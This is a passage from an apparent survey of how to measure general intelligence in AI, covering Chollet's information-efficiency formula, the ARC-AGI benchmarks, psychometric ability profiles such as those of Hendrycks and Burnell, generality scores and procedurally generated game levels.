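$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

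Here θ is the skill threshold for task T, ω is the value of reaching it, and p is the probability of curriculum C. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the system to the threshold, so a system that reaches it half the time gets about half the credit.

### A worked example

Suppose systems A and B both reach the threshold on a single task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.8. To simplify the calculation, we assume that value times skill equals 1 and that each system has only one possible curriculum.

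| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant bits built in | 100 | 600 |
| Relevant bits received in training | 300 | 1,000 |
| Priors + experience | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 |
| Score | 0.8 / 0.4 = 2.0 | 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5 |

An ordinary skill test would rank them equal, but A scores four times as high because it needed a quarter of the information. Priors and experience can add up to less than 1, because A may solve the task with a program other than the shortest one, or to more than 1, because B learns slowly and information it failed to absorb counts again when it reappears.

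The example overstates B's score because it gives both systems the same difficulty. In the full formula, difficulty depends on what the system starts with. B already has 600 of the 1,000 bits, so at most about 400 can be missing. Its difficulty is then no higher than 0.4 and its score no higher than 0.25. Prior knowledge lowers the score both by reducing the numerator and by increasing the denominator.

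The formula does not include computation. Chollet says a tester could add it, along with time, energy or risk, but he left them out because he considered efficient use of information the most useful goal for research in 2019.

### From the formula to ARC-AGI-1

Measuring everything a system knows is impractical, so Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. If they also get the same small amount of experience, any difference in skill should reflect how efficiently they learn. He wrote guidelines for benchmarks that make this comparison and built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to follow as many of them as he could.

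| Chollet's guideline | ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 |
|---|---|
| State the scope, and show that success on the test predicts success elsewhere | Aims at human-like abstract reasoning; no evidence yet on prediction |
| Give the same result when other researchers repeat the test | Fixed tasks, and only an exact answer counts |
| Use tasks unknown to the system and its developer, and indicate how hard the generalisation is | A different rule for each task and 200 private tasks; aims at broad generalisation without measuring it |
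| Limit experience, so that nobody can buy a score with practice data | An average of 3.3 demonstrations per task |
| List all the priors that the test assumes | Core knowledge only |
| Treat people and machines fairly | No language or learned symbols, and people need no practice |

The corpus has 1,000 tasks, each with a few example pairs of grids and a new grid to transform by the same rule. The solver must produce the whole output grid, including its height and width. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of 10 colours. In the original version, the solver had three tries at each test grid and learned only whether each try was right.

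Core knowledge is a theory from developmental psychology about what people are born with or acquire soon after birth. Chollet used four parts of it:

- **Objects** hold together, continue to exist when something hides them, and affect each other by contact. One ARC task asks the solver to clean up shapes covered in stray coloured cells.
- **Agents** pursue goals efficiently. The grids do not move, but a solver may find it helpful to read a pair as the start and end of a journey.
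- **Numbers** are for counting, comparing and simple sums. ARC rarely needs quantities above 10.
- **Geometry** covers ideas such as symmetry, rotation, distance and being inside or outside a shape.

In one task, the first grid of each pair shows a red shape and a blue shape some distance apart. In the second grid, the red shape has moved to touch the blue one. Suppose it moves four cells down in one pair and two cells to the right in another. The first pair alone fits "move red down four cells", but the rule that fits both is "move red towards blue until they touch". To find it, a solver has to see groups of cells as objects, notice which one stays still, and recognize contact as a reason to stop. This is all core knowledge, and the solver doesn't need to have seen the puzzle before.

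Chollet wrote most of the tasks by hand. The C-test generates its letter series by computer, which he considered a weakness because a developer might work out the generating program and use it to solve every item.

### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

The best entry in the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the private tasks. But *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 49% of the tasks were solved by at least one entry, mostly through brute-force program search. This kind of search combines basic operations, such as rotating or recolouring, into a huge number of candidate programs and keeps those that fit the demonstrations.

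Chollet and colleagues treat these solutions as a flaw in the benchmark because they let more computing power raise the score. This objection goes beyond the 2019 formula. The formula would count as priors any useful operations the developer built in, but it would not count the search itself, because trying a million programs on the same three demonstrations adds nothing to experience.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same grid format but combines rules in ways that make searching harder. A solver may have to apply several rules at once, such as cropping the grid to a frame, resizing the coloured objects and fitting each into the hole that matches its shape. Other tasks must be solved in steps because each object's position depends on where the last one went. In some tasks, the rule changes with context, so the colour of a shape's outline might decide whether to stack shapes on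 the left or the right. Other tasks use their own symbols, such as a key in which rectangles with different numbers of holes stand for different colours.

People need longer for the version 2 tasks too. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that an average task takes people about 30 seconds in version 1 and 5 minutes in version 2, although Chollet and colleagues measured an average of 2.7 minutes for version 2. They kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved.

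The 2020 competition winner dropped from 17% on version 1 to 1.6% on version 2, which suggests that the redesign did hold back brute-force search. Other methods also did worse. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches and found that scores fell by a factor of two to three whichever method a system used. They infer a basic weakness in combining rules. The drop alone is weak evidence for that, because a harder test lowers most scores anyway. The best model in their survey had also already reached 84.6% on version 2.

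### Nobody can compute the terms

Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, finds the mathematics unconvincing. The choice of programming language, already a problem for the Legg-Hutter score, can also greatly change a ratio. Suppose a task's generalisation difficulty is 1 bit divided by 100 bits, or 0.01. In another language, both lengths might be a million bits greater, making the difficulty 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, or almost exactly 1. The same task would go from nearly the easiest possible to nearly the hardest. In addition, no computer program can approximate Kolmogorov complexity to within a fixed distance.

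An ARC score is the percentage of tasks solved, with no term for priors, experience or difficulty. Gurevich thinks Chollet's approach doesn't really depend on the formalism, which serves more as inspiration. That seems right, but it means that the formula gives an ARC score no mathematical backing. The score measures learning efficiency only to the extent that the test holds priors and experience equal.

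Chollet suggested a format closer to his definition, in which the solver could ask for new test grids and get feedback on each answer until it was reliably right. Its score would be the amount of feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3's interactive games are a step toward this format.

Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, tried to replace each term with something a computer can calculate. In their test, a model reads an instruction in English, such as to search Google and save the results, and writes a program as a diagram of connected blocks. Comparing two diagrams gives a distance from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). For each test task, their "g-index" adds up a term for every domain i in the training set, where a domain is a group of similar tasks:

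$$\sqrt{e^{12\theta} \sum_i W_i \, \frac{e^{10\Omega_i}}{\rho + E_i}}$$

Here θ is the similarity between the model's program and the correct one. Ω, a proxy for generalisation difficulty, is the distance from the correct program to the nearest training example in the domain. W shrinks as the number of examples grows. E is the logarithm of the computation used in training, and ρ represents priors. The final index is the average over all test tasks.

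They tested the index on four language models of the GPT-2 era. A model with 345 million weights had the highest index, 7,903, although its programs scored only 0.697 for similarity to the correct ones. A model with 1.5 billion weights scored slightly higher for similarity, at 0.708, but it used twice as many examples and about 46 times as much computation, and its index was 6,390. The index can therefore rank a system that learns from fewer examples and less computation above a more skilful one, as Chollet wanted.

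But it has serious weaknesses as a version of his definition. The models had learned from large amounts of text before the experiment, yet Venkatasubramanian and colleagues set ρ to a negligible constant because they didn't know how to measure it. Computation is also a poor substitute for experience, since a model that reads the same page twice uses twice the computation but receives no new information.

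A developer could also raise a model's index by adding irrelevant tasks to its training, provided its performance did not suffer. The formula adds up all the training domains, and the unrelated ones contribute most of the total because the difficulty factor rises steeply with distance. Programs for playing a YouTube video and for scheduling a job are 0.963 apart, which makes the factor about 15,000. For two YouTube programs, the distance is 0.031 and the factor is only about 1.4.

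*Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) takes a more modest approach, using tasks from a known family of rules. The designer sets the difficulty by choosing how many rules, and which ones, to hold out. This gives an exact measure within the family, but even the hardest level is only a small step towards broad generalisation.

### Nobody knows what a trained model starts with

Chollet wrote that systems with more extensive priors than core knowledge should not take a test like ARC. Read strictly, this rule excludes every large language model, because each has already learned from an enormous amount of text. ARC gives only a few demonstrations per task, which limits what a model can learn during the test, but nobody knows how much the model knew beforehand.

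*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information a model holds about a task. The measure is the length of the shortest program that performs the task, minus the length of the shortest program that performs it with access to the model. Chollet's measure of priors uses almost the same subtraction.

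Any program that works puts an upper limit on the second length. In experiments on mathematics problems, translation and following instructions, a 151-kilobyte program was enough to get strong performance from a model on some tasks, so the model was missing very little of what it needed for them. But the experiments gave no comparable figure for the first length, and without it we can't calculate what fraction of the solution the model already had.

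*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes CompressARC, a small network that trains only on the puzzle it is solving. According to Vahdati and colleagues, it has 76,000 weights and solves 20–34% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-1. Networks trained only on ARC data have reached 40.3%, and systems built on language models have reached 87.5%. CompressARC has the lowest score of these but might rank first by Chollet's formula. That ranking is uncertain because its designers knew the ARC format and may have built some of that knowledge into the network.

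Developers have also started using practice data again. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that a developer could generate every possible grid pattern and pay people to label those that fit core knowledge. Success would then reflect the labellers' intelligence. Taken literally, this plan fails for the same reason as Block's table, since there are 10⁹⁰⁰ ways to colour a single 30-by-30 grid.

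How efficiently a system learns new skills can still be measured in part. Vahdati and colleagues report that the winners of the 2025 competition used hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet's guidelines call for tasks that do not allow this, but developers generated their own practice material even though the test tasks were written by hand.

### Grid puzzles may only measure skill at grid puzzles

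All ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tasks have the same structure. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the solver always looks for the simplest rule, and that each test grid has exactly one right answer. A solver can therefore check any candidate rule against the demonstrations before using it. Many problems outside the test can't be checked this way. A doctor, for instance, cannot confirm that a treatment will work for a particular patient before trying it. A system could become very good at proposing and checking rules for grids without being able to do much else.

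People's scores on similar intelligence tests predict how well they do on a wide range of mental tasks, so Chollet thought that a machine that solved ARC from the same priors as people could handle a similar range of tasks. He called this highly speculative and compared it with Newell's hopes for chess. The comparison is apt because Chollet, like Newell, was inferring what a task requires of machines from what it requires of people.

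The human data for ARC-AGI-2 have the same limitation. Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people and found no clear link between their results and their occupation, programming skill, mathematical background or experience with puzzles. This suggests that people do not need specialist knowledge to solve the tasks, but a program can still be specialised for them.

Others doubt that learning efficiency is the right thing to measure. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six definitions of intelligence, including learning efficiency, and prefers the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition, Valiant wanted to know what real-world phenomenon it describes.

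Chollet claims that his definition is useful, not that it is the only correct one. He wrote that a statistical link between benchmark scores and success at a range of real-world tasks would support the benchmark, but he had no such evidence in 2019. When OpenAI's o3 model did well on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, he wrote that the benchmark was "not an acid test for AGI".

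## Measuring a profile of human-like abilities

All of ARC's grid puzzles share one format, so a high score on them is weak evidence of memory, language skill or planning. To avoid depending on one kind of task, psychologists give people a set of short tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and other abilities, and report a score for each. Several research groups have adapted this method for AI systems.

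### Why the g factor does not describe a single machine

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others too. He attributed this to a general factor, g, which accounts for much of the variation between people's scores. In its simplest form, the model for person i's score on test j is

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j \, g_i + u_{ij}$$

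Here g is the person's level on the general factor, λ is how strongly the test depends on it, and u covers everything specific to that person and that test. Researchers estimate λ from the correlations between tests, which they can only calculate by testing many people. They can't calculate these correlations from a single machine's scores on ten tests.

A tester could calculate g for a machine using values of λ from human data, but those values only reflect which abilities go together in people. A machine can have one of these abilities without the others, as Deep Blue did with chess. Even among people, g describes the group, so a population with a strong general factor can still include a few extreme specialists.

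Another option is to test many AI models and look for a general factor among them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) warns that such results are unstable, because the factors found among language models changed within months as new models appeared. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which models' abilities rose with the computation used to train them. A general factor among models may therefore mostly reflect how much their developers could spend on training.

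### Ten domains with equal weights

Later psychologists kept g but added more specific abilities below it. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory has g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. The theory draws on a century of statistical work on test scores, and most major intelligence tests now follow it.

Hendrycks and colleagues used this theory to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They left out physical and sensory abilities such as touch and smell, and divided the rest into ten domains worth 10 points each. A system that scores all 100 points counts as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

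| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
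| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; answer without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two nonsense words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

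Mathematics, reasoning and auditory processing account for 19 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4. Neither model could store new information for later, which Hendrycks and colleagues call perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

The total depends on choices that the psychological theory does not settle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the designers could still choose how to adapt human tests to machines, weight the domains and combine the scores. For example, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad human abilities and counts long-term storage and retrieval as one of them. If Hendrycks and colleagues had also combined these two and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would have scored about 61%.

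The weights within a domain matter too. One of the reasoning tasks asks the system to infer a hidden card-sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. This is close to what Chollet means by acquiring a skill, but the task is worth 1 point out of 100, and GPT-5 did not earn it.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They describe each task with examples rather than tying their definition to a fixed set of questions, and they let anyone grade a system using the best tests available at the time. This makes the definition less likely to become outdated, but two graders can give the same system different totals.

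These scores are now old. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The following month, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared that model's results with the tests that researchers had proposed, and found that nobody had directly evaluated it on some of the proposed dimensions.

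### Averages and minimum levels

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the fault lies in averaging, which lets a strength make up for any weakness. The alternative is a family of means controlled by a number p:

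$$M_p = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}$$

Here the s are the scores in n abilities. When p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more influence to the weakest scores. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the minimum score as p approaches −∞.

Suppose a system scores 90 in knowledge, 90 in mathematics, 90 in reasoning and 10 in memory. The table shows its overall score under each rule, and how that score would change if one ability improved by 10 points.

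| Rule | Score now | Memory rises to 20 | Mathematics rises to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 70 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Geometric mean | 52 | 62 | 53 |
| Harmonic mean | 30 | 48 | 30 |
| Minimum | 10 | 20 | 10 |

A developer can raise the average by working on whichever ability is easiest to improve. Under the other rules, the developer benefits from working on memory.

Fourati's own measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with ordinary averages of 27% and 58% (Fourati's average for GPT-5 is a point above the one in the table of domains). Fourati supports the measure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence, since the two percentages measure different things and could be close by chance.

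A more practical problem is that a single zero reduces the geometric and harmonic means to zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% instead would give about 39%. No memory test is precise enough to justify such a large difference.

Requiring a minimum in every ability can also be too strict. A deaf mathematician would get an overall score of 0, because auditory processing is one of the ten domains. A designer who wants minimums must therefore decide which abilities are essential and how much of each is enough.

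### Placing a system among people

A framework from Google DeepMind uses human performance to set those levels. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier tests did not cover all of human cognition and lacked solid comparisons with people. Shane Legg, who had earlier helped to define universal intelligence, is a co-author.

They list ten faculties. Eight are basic:

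- perception
- generation, which means producing outputs such as speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

The evaluation has three stages. First, testers give the system held-out tasks for each faculty, in varied formats and levels of difficulty, and an independent party checks the tasks and the results. Next, they give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms in each faculty. If 200 people take the memory tasks and the system beats 130 of them, it is at the 65th percentile for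 memory. The percentiles for the ten faculties make up the system's cognitive profile.

Percentiles put different tests on one scale, but they also change the size of the gaps between scores. If nearly everyone gets between 95 and 100 questions right, a system that gets 94 right ranks near the bottom. Two systems that beat everyone in the sample get the same percentile, however far apart their scores are.

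Burnell and colleagues single out systems that score above the human median in all ten faculties. They say such a system matches at least half of the sample, which understates how demanding the standard is. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. Because of the correlations Spearman found, the real share is higher, but still below half. A system could therefore miss this standard and still be as versatile as most people.

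Burnell and colleagues published profiles of hypothetical systems. They consider existing benchmarks inadequate, with large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are also public and therefore open to contamination. They add that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

### Separating capability from generality

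A percentile or an average does not show whether a system fails only on hard tasks or also on easy ones. Hernández-Orallo's separate score for generality takes this into account. In a 2021 version, he and his colleagues measured the difficulty of the tasks a system can solve and how evenly it succeeds at a given difficulty.

A simpler measure of evenness would be how much a system's scores vary between domains, but the result would depend on how the tester groups the tasks. Moving logic puzzles from mathematics to reasoning, for example, could make a system look more even without changing any of its answers.

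Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues instead plot the system's success rate ψ against difficulty h. Capability, written Ψ, is the area under this curve. They then calculate the spread S:

$$S = \sqrt{2 \int h \, \psi(h) \, dh - \Psi^2}$$

Generality is 1 divided by the spread, S. For a given capability, S is smallest when all the successes are on the easiest tasks, and it grows as successes move towards harder ones.

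Suppose task difficulty runs from 0 to 10, with the same number of tasks at each level. Each of these four systems solves half of the tasks.

| System | Success below difficulty 5 | Success above difficulty 5 | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| B | 80% | 20% | 5 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| D | 0% | 100% | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

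System A is fully general up to difficulty 5, so a user knows what to expect from it. System C might be a specialist that solves every number puzzle and no word puzzles. The calculation detects the specialisation even if the puzzles aren't labelled by type, because C fails easy tasks as often as hard ones. A system can also be general without being very capable, like an assistant that handles any simple request but nothing difficult.

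Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues tried the measure on the letter series of the C-test, using results from 48 people and 12 programs. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They could continue some difficult series built on such steps but failed on easy series that followed other patterns.

The measure depends heavily on how the tester defines difficulty. When the researchers compared 419 programs for classifying flowers, a different program was the most general under each of two definitions. There may also be no single definition that suits both people and machines, since AI systems failed for years at ARC puzzles that most people found easy.

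### Predicting success from a task's demands

A single difficulty score also doesn't show why a task is hard. A tax form can be hard because of its arithmetic or its legal vocabulary, and a system might handle one but not the other. Zhou and colleagues therefore rate every task on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the task is and how long it takes. Length has its own scale because a question with ten easy additions produces more errors than a question with one, although the mathematics is no harder.

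Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with a written description and three examples for every level. Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of the questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

They then ran 15 language models on these questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If a tester added many more questions from the hardest level, this percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3.

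The scales can also explain a failure. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2.

To test how well the ratings predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program for each model. It takes a question's 18 ratings, plus how hard the answer is to guess, and estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly. They measured how often the program gave a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random predictions would score 0.5 and perfect ones 1. For comparison, they also trained a language model to predict success from the text of the questions.

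On new questions from familiar tasks, both methods scored 0.84. When Zhou and colleagues withheld entire tasks from training, the demand ratings scored 0.81 and the language model 0.79. On new benchmarks, the ratings' score fell to 0.75 and the language model's fell much further. The ratings also predicted success rates on new tasks more accurately, missing the actual rates by an average of about 2 percentage points, against 7.5 for the language model. Once the questions had ratings, training took 4 seconds on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a specialised processor for the language model.

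These tasks were new to the program making the predictions, but the models it made predictions about may have seen some of them in training, because the questions came from published benchmarks. The scale for how unusual a task is allows for this only in part. The results show that testers can predict where a model will succeed, but they do not establish that the model can handle tasks its developer never anticipated. The questions were also all in text, and only about 300 measured the understanding of other minds.

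### Human categories may not fit machines

Psychologists derived their categories of ability from differences between people, and machines may differ in other ways. GPT-5 got full marks for holding text in memory and none for holding sounds, so its working memory score of 4 out of 10 describes neither ability well. Zhou and colleagues think concepts such as working memory and processing speed offer little insight into AI systems. Burnell and colleagues left speed out of their ten faculties partly because it depends on hardware, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the total score. Under their definition, faster chips could bring a system closer to AGI without changing what it can work out.

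Machines also have abilities that people lack. Some perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance using laser light, and language models take in text without seeing or hearing it. Burnell and colleagues expect more such cases and think some aspects of human cognition will probably be irrelevant to machines.

They reply that their framework concerns what a system can do, whatever mechanism it uses. Planning a journey requires planning, whether a brain or a computer does it. This is reasonable, but it does not show that a system's "planning" score on one set of tasks predicts how well it will do on another. A century of data supports that inference for people, but researchers still have to test it for machines.

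Zhou and colleagues checked their categories on new tasks, and their success at prediction is the best evidence so far that categories people can understand are also useful for machines. It doesn't show that their list is the right one, because they could predict almost as well with only six of the scales. Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Burnell and colleagues have published a comparable check of their own categories.

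### Whether abilities last

A profile can also miss changes over time. Suppose two office assistants learn a new filing procedure on Monday and both get 80% of the files right that afternoon. By Friday, one still gets 80% right, but the other gets 20%. A test on Monday would give them identical profiles, and only a second test after a delay would tell them apart.

Both frameworks partly meet this objection. Hendrycks and colleagues test memory storage with questions about events from earlier that day, the day before or the previous week. Burnell and colleagues distinguish failing to learn something from forgetting it later, and say that a robust system should retain what it learns. But their three stages do not include a schedule for repeating the tests, and a single profile cannot show whether a system's other abilities decline as it learns new things.

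The frameworks also differ on what should count as memory. Developers often make up for poor storage by giving a model a very large context. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a workaround that hides the weakness and fails when a task builds up information over days or weeks. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. A model that forgets everything between sessions could therefore do well on memory in Burnell and colleagues' profile if its harness reliably saves and finds its notes, even though it would still have what Hendrycks and colleagues call amnesia.

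## Building tasks the system has not met

Any test of general intelligence needs novel tasks. To test the household robot, a tester could build unfamiliar kitchens by hand, have a computer program arrange them, or use kitchens in people's homes. AI researchers have tried all three approaches, mostly with games, because a computer can easily run a game and record every move. ARC-AGI-3 is a well-documented example of building tasks by hand.

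### Games without instructions

A player of an ARC-AGI-3 game sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Each game uses only some of seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win. The grid changes only in response to a move, so quick reflexes don't help.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a game called ls20, in which the player moves around a map and has to bring a symbol to a matching object, changing the symbol along the way. Players never see this description. They must find out what each key does, notice that the symbol matters, guess the goal and then plan a route. Unlike the earlier ARC puzzles, which supplied all the evidence at the start, ls20 requires the player to collect it.

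Each game has at least six levels, and *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Suppose one level teaches that a block slides until it hits a wall, and the next teaches that a certain tile rotates the block. A later level might require sliding and rotating the block in the right order, so memorising the earlier moves would not be enough. The design rules also discourage games that repeat a single idea on a larger scale, such as ever bigger mazes.

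The games rely only on core knowledge, which here includes simple physics such as gravity and bouncing. The designers banned letters, digits, pictures of familiar things such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". They also kept the games' informal names private, because a name might reveal the goal.

In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Gregory Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, says the foundation had to hire eleven game developers to build the games. They began with Unity, a widely used game engine, but found it too slow to work with and wrote their own engine in Python. Each game started as a half-page description for colleagues to criticise. The developer then built a prototype, tested it on the team and gave it to people who had never seen it. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, thinking of new games was often harder than programming them. The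 foundation tested 414 candidate games on people, and the finished benchmark has 135.

### When two games are too alike

A developer could prepare for many games at once if they were all versions of the same idea. To check for this, the designers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

Suppose the shortest solutions to two games have 400 lines each and share 300 of them. A program that solves both games needs the shared lines once, plus 100 lines for each game, or 500 in total. That is 37.5% shorter than the 800 lines of the separate programs, so the games count as different even though their solutions share three-quarters of their lines.

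A program that solves both games can't be shorter than the shortest solution to either one. So if both solutions are already as short as possible, the test can reject a pair only when one program of that same length solves both games. The test is stricter when the separate solutions are longer than they need to be, for example, when each lists hundreds of moves that one short search routine could find. A designer who wanted a wider variety of games could set the limit at 25%, which would reject the pair in the example.

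The comparison also covers only pairs of games within the benchmark, so it can't show whether a game resembles an existing one such as Tetris. The designers had to avoid existing games by other means.

### Ruling out luck

The ARC Prize Foundation released three games in July 2025 and kept three more hidden for a competition. The winning program, StochasticGoose, explored more efficiently than random play by using a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture. It completed 18 levels with 255,964 actions, or about 14,000 per level. By comparison, the first level of one public game takes fewer than 5 actions and the sixth about 50. The foundation concluded that programs could beat some of its game designs by brute force, without reasoning.

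The designers ran automated checks on the full benchmark. A program first played at random for up to 50,000 steps to find levels that a player could win by accident. In a run of 1,000,000 steps, every level after the tutorial had to remain unbeaten. The designers used another run of the same length to look for crashes and other faults.

The designers also used a program to map the positions a player can reach in a level and the moves between them. The map includes each position only once, even if several routes lead to it. The program can use this map to calculate the chance that random play will win, or at least put bounds on it. The designers accepted a level only if random play would win no more than once in 10,000 tries.

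Random runs alone could not have enforced that limit. If a try lasts 100 steps, a million steps contain 10,000 tries, and a level that random play wins on average once in 10,000 tries would still have a 37% chance of going unbeaten. The designers made an exception for tutorial levels, which are meant to be easy. Random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries.

A level can meet the limit and still be solvable by trial and error. Suppose a player has to click three buttons in the right order, and each button is one cell in size. With 4,096 cells to choose from, three random clicks would succeed about once in 69 billion tries. But a program that has learned which cells respond, as StochasticGoose did, would need about 27 tries on average. A stricter check would also use a player that avoids actions with no effect.

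A player can also win a level with the wrong idea of how it works. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Anthropic's Opus 4.7 beat the first level of one game in 37 actions on the theory that clicking teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, which involved matching and pushing shapes, and the model never recovered. This is a good reason to have later levels build on earlier ones.

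### Checking that people can solve it

A game can also be too obscure for anyone to work out. An ARC-AGI-3 game qualified only if at least two of its ten human testers completed every level. If fewer succeeded, the game went back to its developer, who could watch recordings to see where people got stuck.

This rules out impossible games, but it is a low bar. A game that only one person in ten could solve would still have about a 26% chance of passing with ten testers, and a developer could revise a rejected game and try again. Many games exceeded the minimum, with six or more people solving each. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that someone has solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

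### What agents learn from generated levels

A program can produce new game levels far faster than a studio can. In CoinRun, for example, the player runs from left to right past generated obstacles to reach a coin. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) used the game to find out how many levels an agent must practise on before it does equally well on new ones. They trained each agent for 256 million steps and tested it on unseen levels from the same generator. The table shows the percentage of levels that two kinds of neural network solved.

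| Levels used in training | Simpler network, training levels | Simpler network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

After training on 100 levels, both networks were nearly perfect on those levels but failed a third of the new ones. The deeper network had almost closed this gap by 4,000 training levels, while the simpler one still had a small gap at 16,000. In a maze game, the gap did not disappear until the agents had trained on about 128,000 mazes.

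A follow-up benchmark, Procgen, has 16 games with generated levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) found that agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels of a game to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. In another experiment, agents trained on levels that always came in the same order. They seemed to make progress, learning to get through the first several levels, but when the order became random, their performance showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game.

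These agents began with no knowledge of the world, so their results are weak evidence of how much practice a current language model would need. But the last row of the table illustrates Chollet's objection to tests with a known generator. The deeper network had learned only CoinRun, yet with unlimited practice it solved 98% of levels it had never seen.

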